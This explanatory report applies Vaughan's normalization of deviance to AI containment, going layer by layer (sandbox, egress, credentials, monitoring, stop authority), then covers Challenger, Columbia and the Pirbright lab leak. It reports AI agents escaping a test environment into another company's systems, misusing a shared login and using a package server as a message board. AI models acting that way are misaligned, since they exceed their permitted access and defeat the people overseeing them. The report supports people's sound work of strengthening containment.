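# Normalization of deviance and the gradual loosening of AI containment

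## What AI containment consists of and why it depends on people

AI containment is the set of technical barriers, monitoring and human procedures that keep an AI system from affecting anything outside a permitted environment. AI companies and government testing bodies rely on it most while they train and test a model, when they do not yet know how it will behave. Their basic tool is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) gave an early definition of containment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most mental tasks. It defined containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment "without authorization" and keeping the testers' observations of it trustworthy. Under this definition, someone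 has to decide what the system is authorized to do.

Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use the word more narrowly. They separate containment, which limits what a system is able to do, from supervision of what it does. The wider sense suits this report better because people set the limits, check them and relax them. These limits can weaken gradually when people grant an exception to a containment rule, nothing bad follows, and the next exception is easier to grant. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a process in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster and called it normalization of deviance. Whether it could leave an AI system contained in the written rules but not in practice depends partly on what the containment consists of.

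### One test run and its five layers

Suppose a laboratory has trained a new model and wants to know how well it repairs old software. An engineer gives the model a broken payroll program, a command line and permission to install software packages, starts two hundred copies of the test one evening, and goes home. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, and testers often run such evaluations with some production safeguards switched off. The model works as an agent, which means it uses its tools to take one step after another without a person typing instructions in between.

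The first layer, host isolation, separates the agent from the underlying machine. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one common design. The model runs outside the sandbox, and the testing software passes into the sandbox only the commands that the model requests. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide for software developers, a sandboxed agent can open the files of the project it is working on but cannot access the rest of the host's files or its other processes. In the payroll test, the agent should see only the payroll program on the machine.

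Host isolation weakens as people find flaws in the sandboxing software. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public catalogue of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they checked had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. Somebody therefore has to install updates. Somebody also has to match the strength of the sandbox to the test. AISI's toolkit includes light containers for getting started and full virtual machines, which imitate a whole separate computer, for high-risk work. Because the payroll archive is large and copying it two hundred times takes an hour, the engineer might loosen the isolation slightly by letting all the copies share one folder on the host.

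Network limits are harder to keep simple, because the agent needs software packages and most packages are hosted on the public internet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used an internal mirror, a company-run server from which test environments could fetch packages without contacting public sites. Some tests could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the strictness of the rules varied between workloads. Engineers call traffic that leaves a restricted environment egress, and maintaining the limits mostly means keeping the list of permitted egress destinations up to date. Someone must delete a destination when the task that needed it ends, and must occasionally test the forbidden routes to confirm that they are still blocked. The limits can loosen when a package is missing from the mirror and an engineer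 opens a route to the public site for one evening, but nobody closes it before the next month's test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environments had no direct internet access. OpenAI concluded that this restriction is insufficient when a workload can reach a shared service that has its own route to the internet. A package mirror with such a route is therefore part of the containment and needs its own upkeep, even if an engineer thinks of it as routine infrastructure.

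The third layer is credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. The rule is to keep them out of the sandbox where possible. In the setup described in the University of Cambridge guide, when a developer signs in to Claude from inside a sandbox, the token stays on the host, and the host's other secrets stay out of the sandbox unless the developer deliberately passes them in. If an agent does need a credential, someone has to issue it, limit what it opens, set an expiry date and cancel it afterwards. Two hundred copies of a test would mean two hundred credentials to manage, so it is tempting to use one shared login. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a login for its package server, and the company stopped giving it to new workloads in July 2026 after agents misused it. OpenAI has since also been reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that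 stay in force whether or not anyone is using them.

Host isolation, network limits and credentials all restrict what the agent can reach. Monitoring tracks what the agent does within those limits, and it is also how people find out that another layer has failed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring as of August. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to review the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored model, which is a lot to use continuously on checks that usually find nothing. The company also acknowledges that its earlier monitoring, which focused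 on the work it considered riskiest, did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

Staff have to confirm that the logs are still arriving, test the alarm, and adjust it when it rings too often. Those adjustments can also loosen this layer of containment. For example, the payroll agent triggers the same harmless alert forty times a night, and by the second week someone has raised the threshold. Babcock and colleagues foresaw this problem with tripwires, automatic monitors that shut a system down when they detect an anomaly. They wrote that developers who thought a tripwire was giving false alarms might ignore or disable it "to disastrous effect".

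The last layer is the people who can approve an exception or stop the run. AISI expects them to decide case by case, with a senior person who answers for the risk and a technical lead who understands the setup. Above all, they need stop authority, the recognized power to halt a run, test or deployment without first proving that harm will follow. If the payroll test raises a serious alert at two in the morning, the response may depend on whether staff must prove the danger before they can stop the test. Under the rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026, the most serious alerts go at once to its safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's technical report lists two items that were still unfinished that month: tools for halting evaluations by type across the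 company, and a clearer statement of who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve its return to service.

This layer needs a staffed rota, rehearsals, a stop button that works, and a name and an end date on every exception. It can loosen without any technical change. For example, the engineer on call, who is supposed to pause the run, might phone the test's owner first, and the owner might recognize the behaviour and say to leave it. After this happens a few times, phoning first becomes the procedure.

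The earlier loosenings were also human decisions. Someone chose to share the folder, leave the route open, reuse the login or raise the threshold, and each time had a sensible reason. To notice later how far practice had moved, a colleague would need a written standard to compare it with, and often there may not be one. When AISI released its engineering playbook in June 2026, it described much of the infrastructure around AI testing as invisible, rarely documented and built from scratch by each team.

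### What the early writers assumed about the keepers

The idea that a contained AI is only as safe as the people overseeing it predates the systems themselves. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a very restricted design, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this "presents considerable challenges". An oracle has no hands or network connection, so it can affect the world only through a person who reads its answers and acts on them. Even if the technical containment is perfect, safety still depends on that person's restraint.

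Bostrom, a philosopher, returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, he thought boxing was difficult because a system must interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. In remarks that appear in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said the weak point was the human gatekeepers, whom a superintelligent system might trick into letting it out. He thought such limits could be useful early in development but did not expect them to hold a superintelligence even for a short time.

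In both works, a cleverer mind outwits its keeper. Babcock and colleagues shared that worry, but they also considered ordinary keepers working to a deadline. Their 2017 guidelines sort containment by how much it burdens the people who work under it. Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence, for instance by restricting its output to a few yes-or-no answers. Light containment covers the firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes that a team can set up with little trouble. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as a second set of supervisors whom the laboratory tests with varied drills.

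Babcock and colleagues did not expect researchers to accept heavy containment measures. In a race between laboratories, such measures "would cause anyone applying them to fall behind", and their 2016 paper had already called the measures then available too burdensome for competitive projects. Accident researchers call this production pressure, in which deadlines, costs or competitors make safety work look like delay. Babcock and colleagues also predicted that a container might be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher would break something essential to its security to get past a limitation. The likely causes they gave were that the container conflicted with the researcher's usual tools or was too tedious to configure.

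They were more hopeful about the keepers. Only a very small number of people would need to deal directly with the system, so a laboratory could screen and train them carefully, although those few might then face extremely clever trickery. They pictured the workaround as a researcher losing patience and breaking something. But screening does little to prevent a series of small exceptions, each reviewed and approved by colleagues, because the people approving them are the careful, well-trained staff.

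### How tools and internet access changed the default

The guidelines dealt mainly with systems "tested under laboratory conditions, where physical disconnection from the internet is possible". Such disconnection is no longer practical for much current work. Many of AISI's evaluations require the agent to use services outside the institute's control, for example to browse documentation, work with code repositories or call third-party tools. OpenAI's research environment was designed to give an agent a usable computer, in some configurations with a browser. Outside the laboratory, Anthropic shipped three agentic products in two years, the chat service claude.ai, the programming tool Claude Code and the office assistant Claude Cowork, and its engineers found that each needed its own containment architecture.

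In the older picture of containment, a team started with a sealed box and had to justify every opening. A team testing an agent now starts with a list of what the agent needs to work and decides what to withhold. AISI points out that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need during a long task, so a team can either grant broad permissions at the start or grant narrow ones and amend them whenever a run fails. Exceptions become routine under either policy, and people who request network access for an agent don't think of it as weakening containment.

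The number of people responsible for containment has also grown. It now includes every engineer who configures a run and, for commercial products, the customers, who have not been screened. Machines can do some of the checking. In July 2026, AISI reported an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform. But a person still has to read the findings and decide which ones to fix.

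### Accepted deviance and three things that resemble it

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people repeatedly review and accept a departure from a safety standard until they treat it as normal. They usually know about the departure but judge it tolerable because nothing has gone wrong so far. They then compare the next, slightly larger departure with the last one they accepted instead of with the original standard, a mistake known as baseline shift. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Normalization of deviance is narrower than drift, which covers any gradual movement of practice away from the written or original standard, whatever the cause.

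Two facts help to distinguish normalization of deviance from other kinds of containment failure: whether the setup met the organization's own standard and, if it did not, whether anyone knew.

Deviance is accepted when the setup or the agent's conduct departs from the standard and people knowingly allow it. A possible example is a decision made on June 27, 2026. OpenAI later reported that staff traced suspicious network scanning to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop. Normalization would require repeated decisions of this kind.

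A latent error is a departure that nobody has accepted because nobody knows about it. In the payroll test, a mistyped firewall rule would leave an unintended route open, possibly for months.

A deliberate exemption is a gap in containment that the standard permits in advance and for a stated reason. For example, OpenAI runs its cybersecurity evaluations without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, because the filters would prevent it from measuring what the model can do.

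The remaining possibility is that the setup meets the standard but a barrier fails because of an unforeseen weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package server's software that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about.

A case can move from one class to another. Cybersecurity tests are exempt from filters because a sandbox contains them, so if the sandbox weakens, that reason no longer justifies leaving the filters off. An unforeseen flaw becomes accepted deviance if someone reports it and the runs continue unchanged. Dated records of who knew what and what they decided provide the evidence for this.

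## How NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals

Vaughan developed her theory from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the dated records of the case span nine years. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lifting off from Florida, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through the rubber seals of a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. NASA had known for more than four years that gas sometimes damaged these seals, although their designers had not expected it to touch them at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, collected the memos, review charts and testimony that show how NASA came to accept the damage.

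Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each motor travelled by rail in segments, which crews in Florida stacked. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, a tongue on one rim fitted into a groove on the other. Two O-rings, rubber rings about a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap. The primary ring was meant to contain the gas, the secondary ring was its backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. The joint at the motor's nozzle also had two rings. A field joint failed on Challenger, but the most alarming damage before the accident occurred in a nozzle joint.

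### From no erosion to acceptable erosion, 1977 to 1984

In September 1977, engineers tested the strength of a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The pressure bent the field joint open, though they had expected it to squeeze the joint tighter. They named this effect joint rotation. Thiokol thought it did not matter much, because the rings had leaked only in the last of 20 cycles of pressure and release. But Leon Ray of Marshall called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In January 1978, he and his branch chief, John Miller, wrote that they saw "no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards". A year later they objected that the joint violated industry practice and that the secondary ring failed a requirement in Thiokol's contract.

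Managers kept the design and added thin metal shims to tighten the fit. By 1980 they had seven full-scale test firings without a leak, and they gave these more weight than the pressure tests. In November 1980, NASA classed the joint as "1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. According to the same document, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum. Before the shuttle first flew, managers were already judging the joint by a series of successful firings instead of by the contract.

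The first erosion in flight occurred on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, when hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring. The standard allowed no erosion. Engineers blamed a hole in the putty and planned to refrigerate the putty before assembly. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of Marshall's official history *Power to Explore*, Marshall told NASA headquarters about the damage but did not raise it at the next flight readiness review. At these reviews, NASA and its contractors certified a shuttle for launch. The reviews began with the contractor and moved up through Marshall's project managers (Level III) and the shuttle program office in Houston (Level II) to headquarters (Level I). Since the 1981 erosion was never on the agenda, no one at any level formally accepted it.

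New tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and in December they removed the "R" from the joint's classification. The joint then no longer met NASA's requirement that such systems survive at least one failure, so headquarters waived the requirement for it on March 28, 1983, days before the next launch. Two shuttle officials later told the Commission that the waiver was issued to let that mission fly, though the man who signed it denied any connection. Despite the new classification, most managers still believed the backup would work unless badly matched parts left too large a gap.

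In February 1984, a mission came back with erosion in both a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and the review for the next flight had to address it. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed, which left a margin of 0.005 inches, or a little over 5 percent. Headquarters approved the flight on March 30, accepting that some erosion might occur. *The Challenger Accident* says Marshall had diluted a standard of no erosion into one of "acceptable erosion" with a numerical margin.

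Meanwhile, one of NASA's safety checks was making erosion more common. After assembly, crews forced gas between the two rings to see whether they held. A new putty could hold the gas by itself and hide a faulty ring, so engineers raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. At the higher pressures the gas blew holes in the putty, and in flight these holes directed jets of hot gas at the primary ring. At the nozzle joint, 12 percent of flights had damage or leakage with the 50-pound check, 56 percent with the 100-pound check and 88 percent with the 200-pound check. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA understood the connection, but they preferred a damaged ring that they had tested to an undamaged one that might never seal. That choice was defensible on any single flight, but it also led them to expect erosion.

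### The cold launch and the waived constraint, 1985

The mission of January 24, 1985, launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot blew past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal". At Marshall's review in February, Thiokol's engineers said that cold made such leakage more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. But they concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". They were now comparing the damage with earlier flights and with the margin from 1984, and they regarded such cold as rare for Florida.

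An 18-page analysis had shrunk to a one-page chart by the time it reached headquarters, and the chart did not mention temperature. It listed redundancy among the reasons the risk was acceptable, although NASA had officially stopped classifying the joint as redundant in 1982. That summer Thiokol reported the results of a bench test in which engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that in flight the secondary ring had only a slight chance of sealing later than a third of a second after ignition.

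A worse surprise came in June, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April mission. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eaten 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had also damaged the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by placing a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stood until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described it to the Commission as a duty to check before each launch that the latest observations were "within our experience base". He waived the constraint for six flights in a row and then for Challenger. (Marshall's history counts six waivers in all.)

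Mulloy did have a technical reason. Engineers believed that the 100-pound leak check had missed a bad ring on the April mission and that the 200-pound check would catch one. But the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, pointed out that confidence in the field joint rested on the same kind of calculation of maximum erosion that had failed at the nozzle. After that failure, Marshall put no constraint on the field joint.

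Boisjoly saw the same connection, and in a memo of July 31 he warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if this kind of failure began in a field joint, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", and people could die. Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals but gave it only five full-time engineers. In an August briefing, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical", but also that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission later judged that the history of erosion in that briefing should have been enough for headquarters to require a fix before the next flight.

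In December, before the redesign was finished, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's engineering director had wanted fewer old items on the list. Staff marked the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy later said that the entry was a mistake and that he had rejected the proposal. The closure made little difference to Challenger's readiness review, because the constraint had not appeared in any earlier review papers either.

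### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. At 8:45 the evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a conference call with managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. The engineers presented evidence of soot from the cold launch and the results of the bench test. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or above, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

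Someone on the call pointed out that an October mission at 75°F had also leaked soot, which weakened the engineers' case. When the others asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't. He could say only that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered more of the joint. Everyone was looking at flights with damage, and neither Thiokol nor NASA compared them with the undamaged flights before the launch. When the Commission later did so, the link to temperature was clear. Field joints had shown distress on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

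Mulloy did not accept the recommendation. He argued that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to invent one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. By one account, which he did not quite deny, he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line but took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

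In an ordinary review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready, so missing data counted against a launch. On this call, the engineers had to show that the hardware would fail. Lund told the Commission that he realized this only days later: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it, because no shuttle had flown in such cold and the joints had survived every earlier flight. The lack of data from flights in such cold should have been a reason to wait, but it now counted in favour of launching.

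Mulloy may not have seen this as a reversal. He treated launching as the default when no rule forbade it, and he expected anyone who wanted a new rule to justify it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, thought a limit already existed, because he understood that the motor was qualified only at 40°F and above. Mulloy replied that the figure referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", since so large a mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours at 100 below zero. If McDonald was right about the limit's intent, a written standard was still in force that night, and Mulloy's reading left it with no practical effect.

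Thiokol's final rationale gave two main grounds for confidence. The primary ring could erode three times as deeply as in the worst previous case and still seal, and if it failed, the secondary ring was in position. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the first of these was not a safety factor. He compared the seal to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load, to allow for hidden flaws and unexpected strains. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so there was no safety margin in the fact that gas had eaten only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test.

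Feynman added that nobody understood why erosion varied so much between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times worse on the next one. Thiokol's mathematical model did not help much, because it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points lay at twice the value it predicted. The margin also depended on the primary ring sealing. Mulloy himself testified that the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches applied only if it did, and Boisjoly was afraid that night that the cold would keep it from sealing in time.

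### Vaughan's five steps and three causes

Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to write about misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers" to her. In the National Archives, she instead found people following an established procedure and using a technical language that the commissioners had misunderstood. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describes a five-step cycle in which a signal of danger appears, someone officially acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies.

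The spring of 1984 fits the cycle closely. The eroded rings were the signal, and Thiokol acknowledged it in a problem report. The calculation and the laboratory test made up the review. Headquarters accepted the risk on March 30, and the shuttle flew on April 6. It came back safely, with more erosion. The baseline shifts between cycles because each safe return becomes part of the evidence for the next. In 1981 NASA judged erosion against the expectation that a ring should not erode at all, in 1984 against a calculated maximum, and in 1985 against whatever earlier flights had survived. That December, Mulloy reported no anomalies from a mission on which both nozzle joints had eroded. He later explained that NASA no longer counted erosion as an anomaly because it had accepted erosion and even expected it.

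Parts of this history do not fit the cycle. The 1981 erosion never reached the formal review at which officials could have accepted it. Some people also remembered the original standard. Mulloy told investigators that the joint in 1984 "wasn't performing to the standards that we set for ourselves". The people who first allowed an exception to the standard knew they were doing so, but in later reviews, officials stopped mentioning the standard.

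Vaughan attributed the process to three causes. The first was that working groups produce shared beliefs. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol tested, repaired and flew the joint together, and each successful repair made them more confident that they understood it. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that bench tests had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. Some of the agreement was closer to resignation. Ben Powers, a propulsion engineer at Marshall, recalled in *The Challenger Accident* that "we had been turned down over and over", and that he and his colleagues then accepted that the design would not change and did their best with the joint they had.

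Her second cause was a culture of production. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, describes schedule pressure, scarce resources and competition for funds so familiar that engineers and managers saw nothing deviant in trading them off against safety. Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of its contract's value for low costs and timely delivery but at most 1 percent for its safety record, and it faced no penalty for anomalies in flight. It paid for the redesign of the seals itself. To get more money from NASA, it would have had to file a change request and so admit that its design had failed.

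The third cause, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's divisions keep information from the people who need it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) mentions "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which sounds more deliberate than Vaughan meant. The 18-page analysis reached headquarters as a single page without anyone needing to hide it, because the top-level reviews had many other projects to cover. In 1983, NASA had also reduced what Marshall had to report to Level II because it now considered the shuttle an operational vehicle. Marshall was still supposed to report problems as serious as the O-rings, but its managers could treat them as internal matters.

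### Did the managers know?

In the simpler account that many people have given, managers under schedule pressure knew of the danger and overrode the engineers who warned them. Much of the testimony about the teleconference supports this. Boisjoly said no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching and nobody asked for his view of the final text. He felt the managers were under "a lot of pressure to launch". McDonald told Marshall's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside its qualified range. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against its own engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's contract was then up for renewal, and NASA was asking other companies for proposals to become a second supplier.

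The Commission, however, judged that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers had believed the erosion to be critical, and it found that the officials with final authority never heard of the engineers' objections. These findings make it hard to believe the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with seven lives. It is also hard to see why managers who were gambling would have charted the erosion and presented it at one review after another. Vaughan's account explains this better, and it also explains why Thiokol's own engineers had called the joint acceptable in February 1985 and why, as Mulloy recalled, nobody had ever recommended keeping the shuttle grounded until the erosion stopped.

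Vaughan's account explains the evening before the launch less well. A shared belief cannot explain the reversal, because that belief had broken down by 8:45 p.m., when Thiokol's engineers were recommending against a launch and their own vice president was presenting the recommendation. Over the next two hours, the burden of proof and the authority to decide both shifted. Pressure from a powerful customer on a nervous contractor better explains the half hour Thiokol spent off the line. Vaughan could reply that the engineers lost because they broke the group's rule that claims need numbers. That may explain why Mulloy was unpersuaded, but not why four managers then settled the question without the engineers.

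Psych Safety's summary also attributes to Vaughan the finding that no one broke any rules, which is wrong as stated. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Individual managers' decisions, as well as the organization's structure, kept the objections from reaching higher levels. On the afternoon before the launch, Marshall's Judson Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the head of Level II, in case Thiokol wanted a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to tell him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but neither mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy testified that Marshall had resolved the matter at its own level. The Commission saw a habit at Marshall of containing its problems, though the decision not to tell Aldrich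 doesn't by itself show whether the managers were honestly respecting a reporting boundary or hiding behind it.

*The Challenger Accident* sides with the managers and argues that the Commission interpreted the history with hindsight, ignoring all the evidence that had made the joint look safe. This history of Marshall relies heavily on its staff's testimony, but the point about hindsight is fair. It also quotes Mulloy's own second thoughts two years after the inquiry. If there was one fatal error, he said, it was looking at a completely destroyed primary ring and a damaged secondary ring in 1985 and concluding that this was acceptable to fly with. Many people made that error of judgment over several weeks of review, so it fits Vaughan's account better than an explanation centered on the teleconference.

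Feynman found the same decline in standards in the shuttle's main engines, which had different engineers and a different contractor. This suggests that the cause was not just a few bad managers. At first, an engine part qualified for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds, even though it had already found a crack at that running time. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, so they treated cracks as a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem.

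### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and reorganized its safety work. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that as one shuttle after another landed safely, NASA's engineers and managers had come to see the strikes as inevitable, and to treat them as a maintenance issue or an acceptable risk.

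The board's report echoed the findings on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine. At a NASA lunch after its release, a woman in tears told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again." Vaughan took part in the board's inquiry, so its agreement with her gives her theory less support than an independent finding would. The foam strikes are stronger evidence because they involved a different part of the shuttle and a different hazard, and NASA came to treat them as normal after it had already lost a crew this way and publicly studied the reasons.

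## How containment failed at the Pirbright and Dugway laboratories

Two biological laboratories, Pirbright in England and Dugway in the United States, had failures in containment barriers rather than in parts of a working vehicle, like NASA's seals and foam. The Pirbright failure came to light on August 3, 2007, when tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a beef farm in Surrey. The disease seldom kills adult animals, but it spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs, and an epidemic in 2001 had cost Britain about £8 billion. By the next day, scientists had identified the strain. Nobody believed it was still circulating in nature, but two organizations at Pirbright, 4.5 kilometres from the infected field, had been working with it in July.

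The government banned livestock movements across Great Britain that night. It lifted the ban in stages and declared the outbreak over on September 8, but reimposed the ban four days later when another farm tested positive. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, a review for the prime minister, counted eight infected premises and 2,160 slaughtered animals. The outbreak cost Defra, the government's farming and environment department, an estimated £47 million and the livestock industry an estimated £100 million.

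### The drain as a containment barrier

A public research council owned the Pirbright site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a publicly funded laboratory. IAH sublet part of it to Merial, a vaccine company. IAH mostly handled small amounts of virus, while Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres. Both disinfected their liquid waste and piped it to a final treatment plant that IAH ran. Their pipes joined on IAH's land before reaching the plant.

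The first disinfection could not be relied on to kill all the virus. Spratt (2007) estimated in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that even if it destroyed 99.99 percent of the virus left in Merial's waste, the two batches from July would still have put about a billion infectious units into the pipe. Defra's inspectors knew that live virus might get that far, so they counted the pipes as part of the site's containment at the strictest of four levels, which meant that the pipes must not leak.

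After the outbreak, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had the drains surveyed. The surveyors found misaligned joints, tree roots, corrosion and a manhole that could overflow. They saw nothing that would cause much concern in an ordinary drain, but these drains had to serve as a containment barrier. Process Engineering's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* quotes HSE's lead investigator as saying that neither the drains nor their record keeping, maintenance and monitoring met the required standard.

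Most likely, live virus leaked into the soil, heavy rain on July 20 helped bring it to the surface, and construction lorries carried contaminated mud down the lane beside the farm, but nobody proved this. Spratt's group had no evidence of virus in the soil, and genetic comparison could not show which organization's stock had escaped. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), HSE thought that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, although the company had met its duty to treat the waste first. The evidence relevant to drift is about what people knew of the pipes, and it is much firmer than the evidence about the virus's route.

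### Four years of letters about the pipes

IAH, Merial, Defra and the research council had been writing to one another since 2003 about replacing the pipes, some of which were by then about 50 years old. IAH's biological safety officer spent four years trying to get the funding agreed. Spratt attributes the delay to the cost, the specification, a disagreement over how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for, and changing plans to rebuild the site.

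The rebuilding plans probably made it easier to put off replacing the old pipes. A review in 2002 had described parts of the laboratory as "shabby", and in 2005 the government agreed to spend £121 million on new buildings, due to be ready in about 2012. New pipes for the old buildings might have been used for only a few years. That was a reasonable budget concern, but the old pipes were still carrying virus. Spratt's group wrote that the prospect of a new facility could not excuse a failure to invest in the existing one.

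The treatment plant at the end of the pipe had a similar history. Staff took an unreliable modern heat-treatment plant out of service in 2003. The site switched to chemical treatment as a stop-gap and was still using it in 2007. In August 2006, rain overloaded the plant, and work in the restricted areas stopped for a day so that treatment could catch up. Twice that year, valve failures released waste to the sewer before its treatment was complete. IAH reported both incidents to Defra and judged that neither created a risk of infection. At the end of 2006, IAH's regular reports to Defra went from four a year to two.

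Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the pipe. IAH's safety officer, who had been asking for new pipes, did not know that Merial thought so, so he lacked what may have been his best argument for them. Defra could have connected the request for new pipes with the risk of live virus in them, because it had taken part in the correspondence about the pipes and had written to Merial in August 2004 that the waste was still potentially contaminated and needed containment until it reached the final plant.

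Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits Pirbright well, since nobody seems to have hidden anything. The research laboratory and the vaccine unit began as one organization with one set of drains, then separated. Merial's production later grew far beyond what the drains' designers had expected. Merial paid IAH by the cubic metre to treat its waste, so IAH knew how much liquid was arriving but not what Merial believed it contained. Merial's site director also led on biological safety, so the same person had to weigh safety against the company's commercial interests.

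*A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) could not establish who was ultimately in charge of biosecurity for the Pirbright site as a whole. Employers who shared a site had a legal duty to cooperate on safety when they handled human pathogens, but not when they handled pathogens that harm only animals.

### What the regulator knew and accepted

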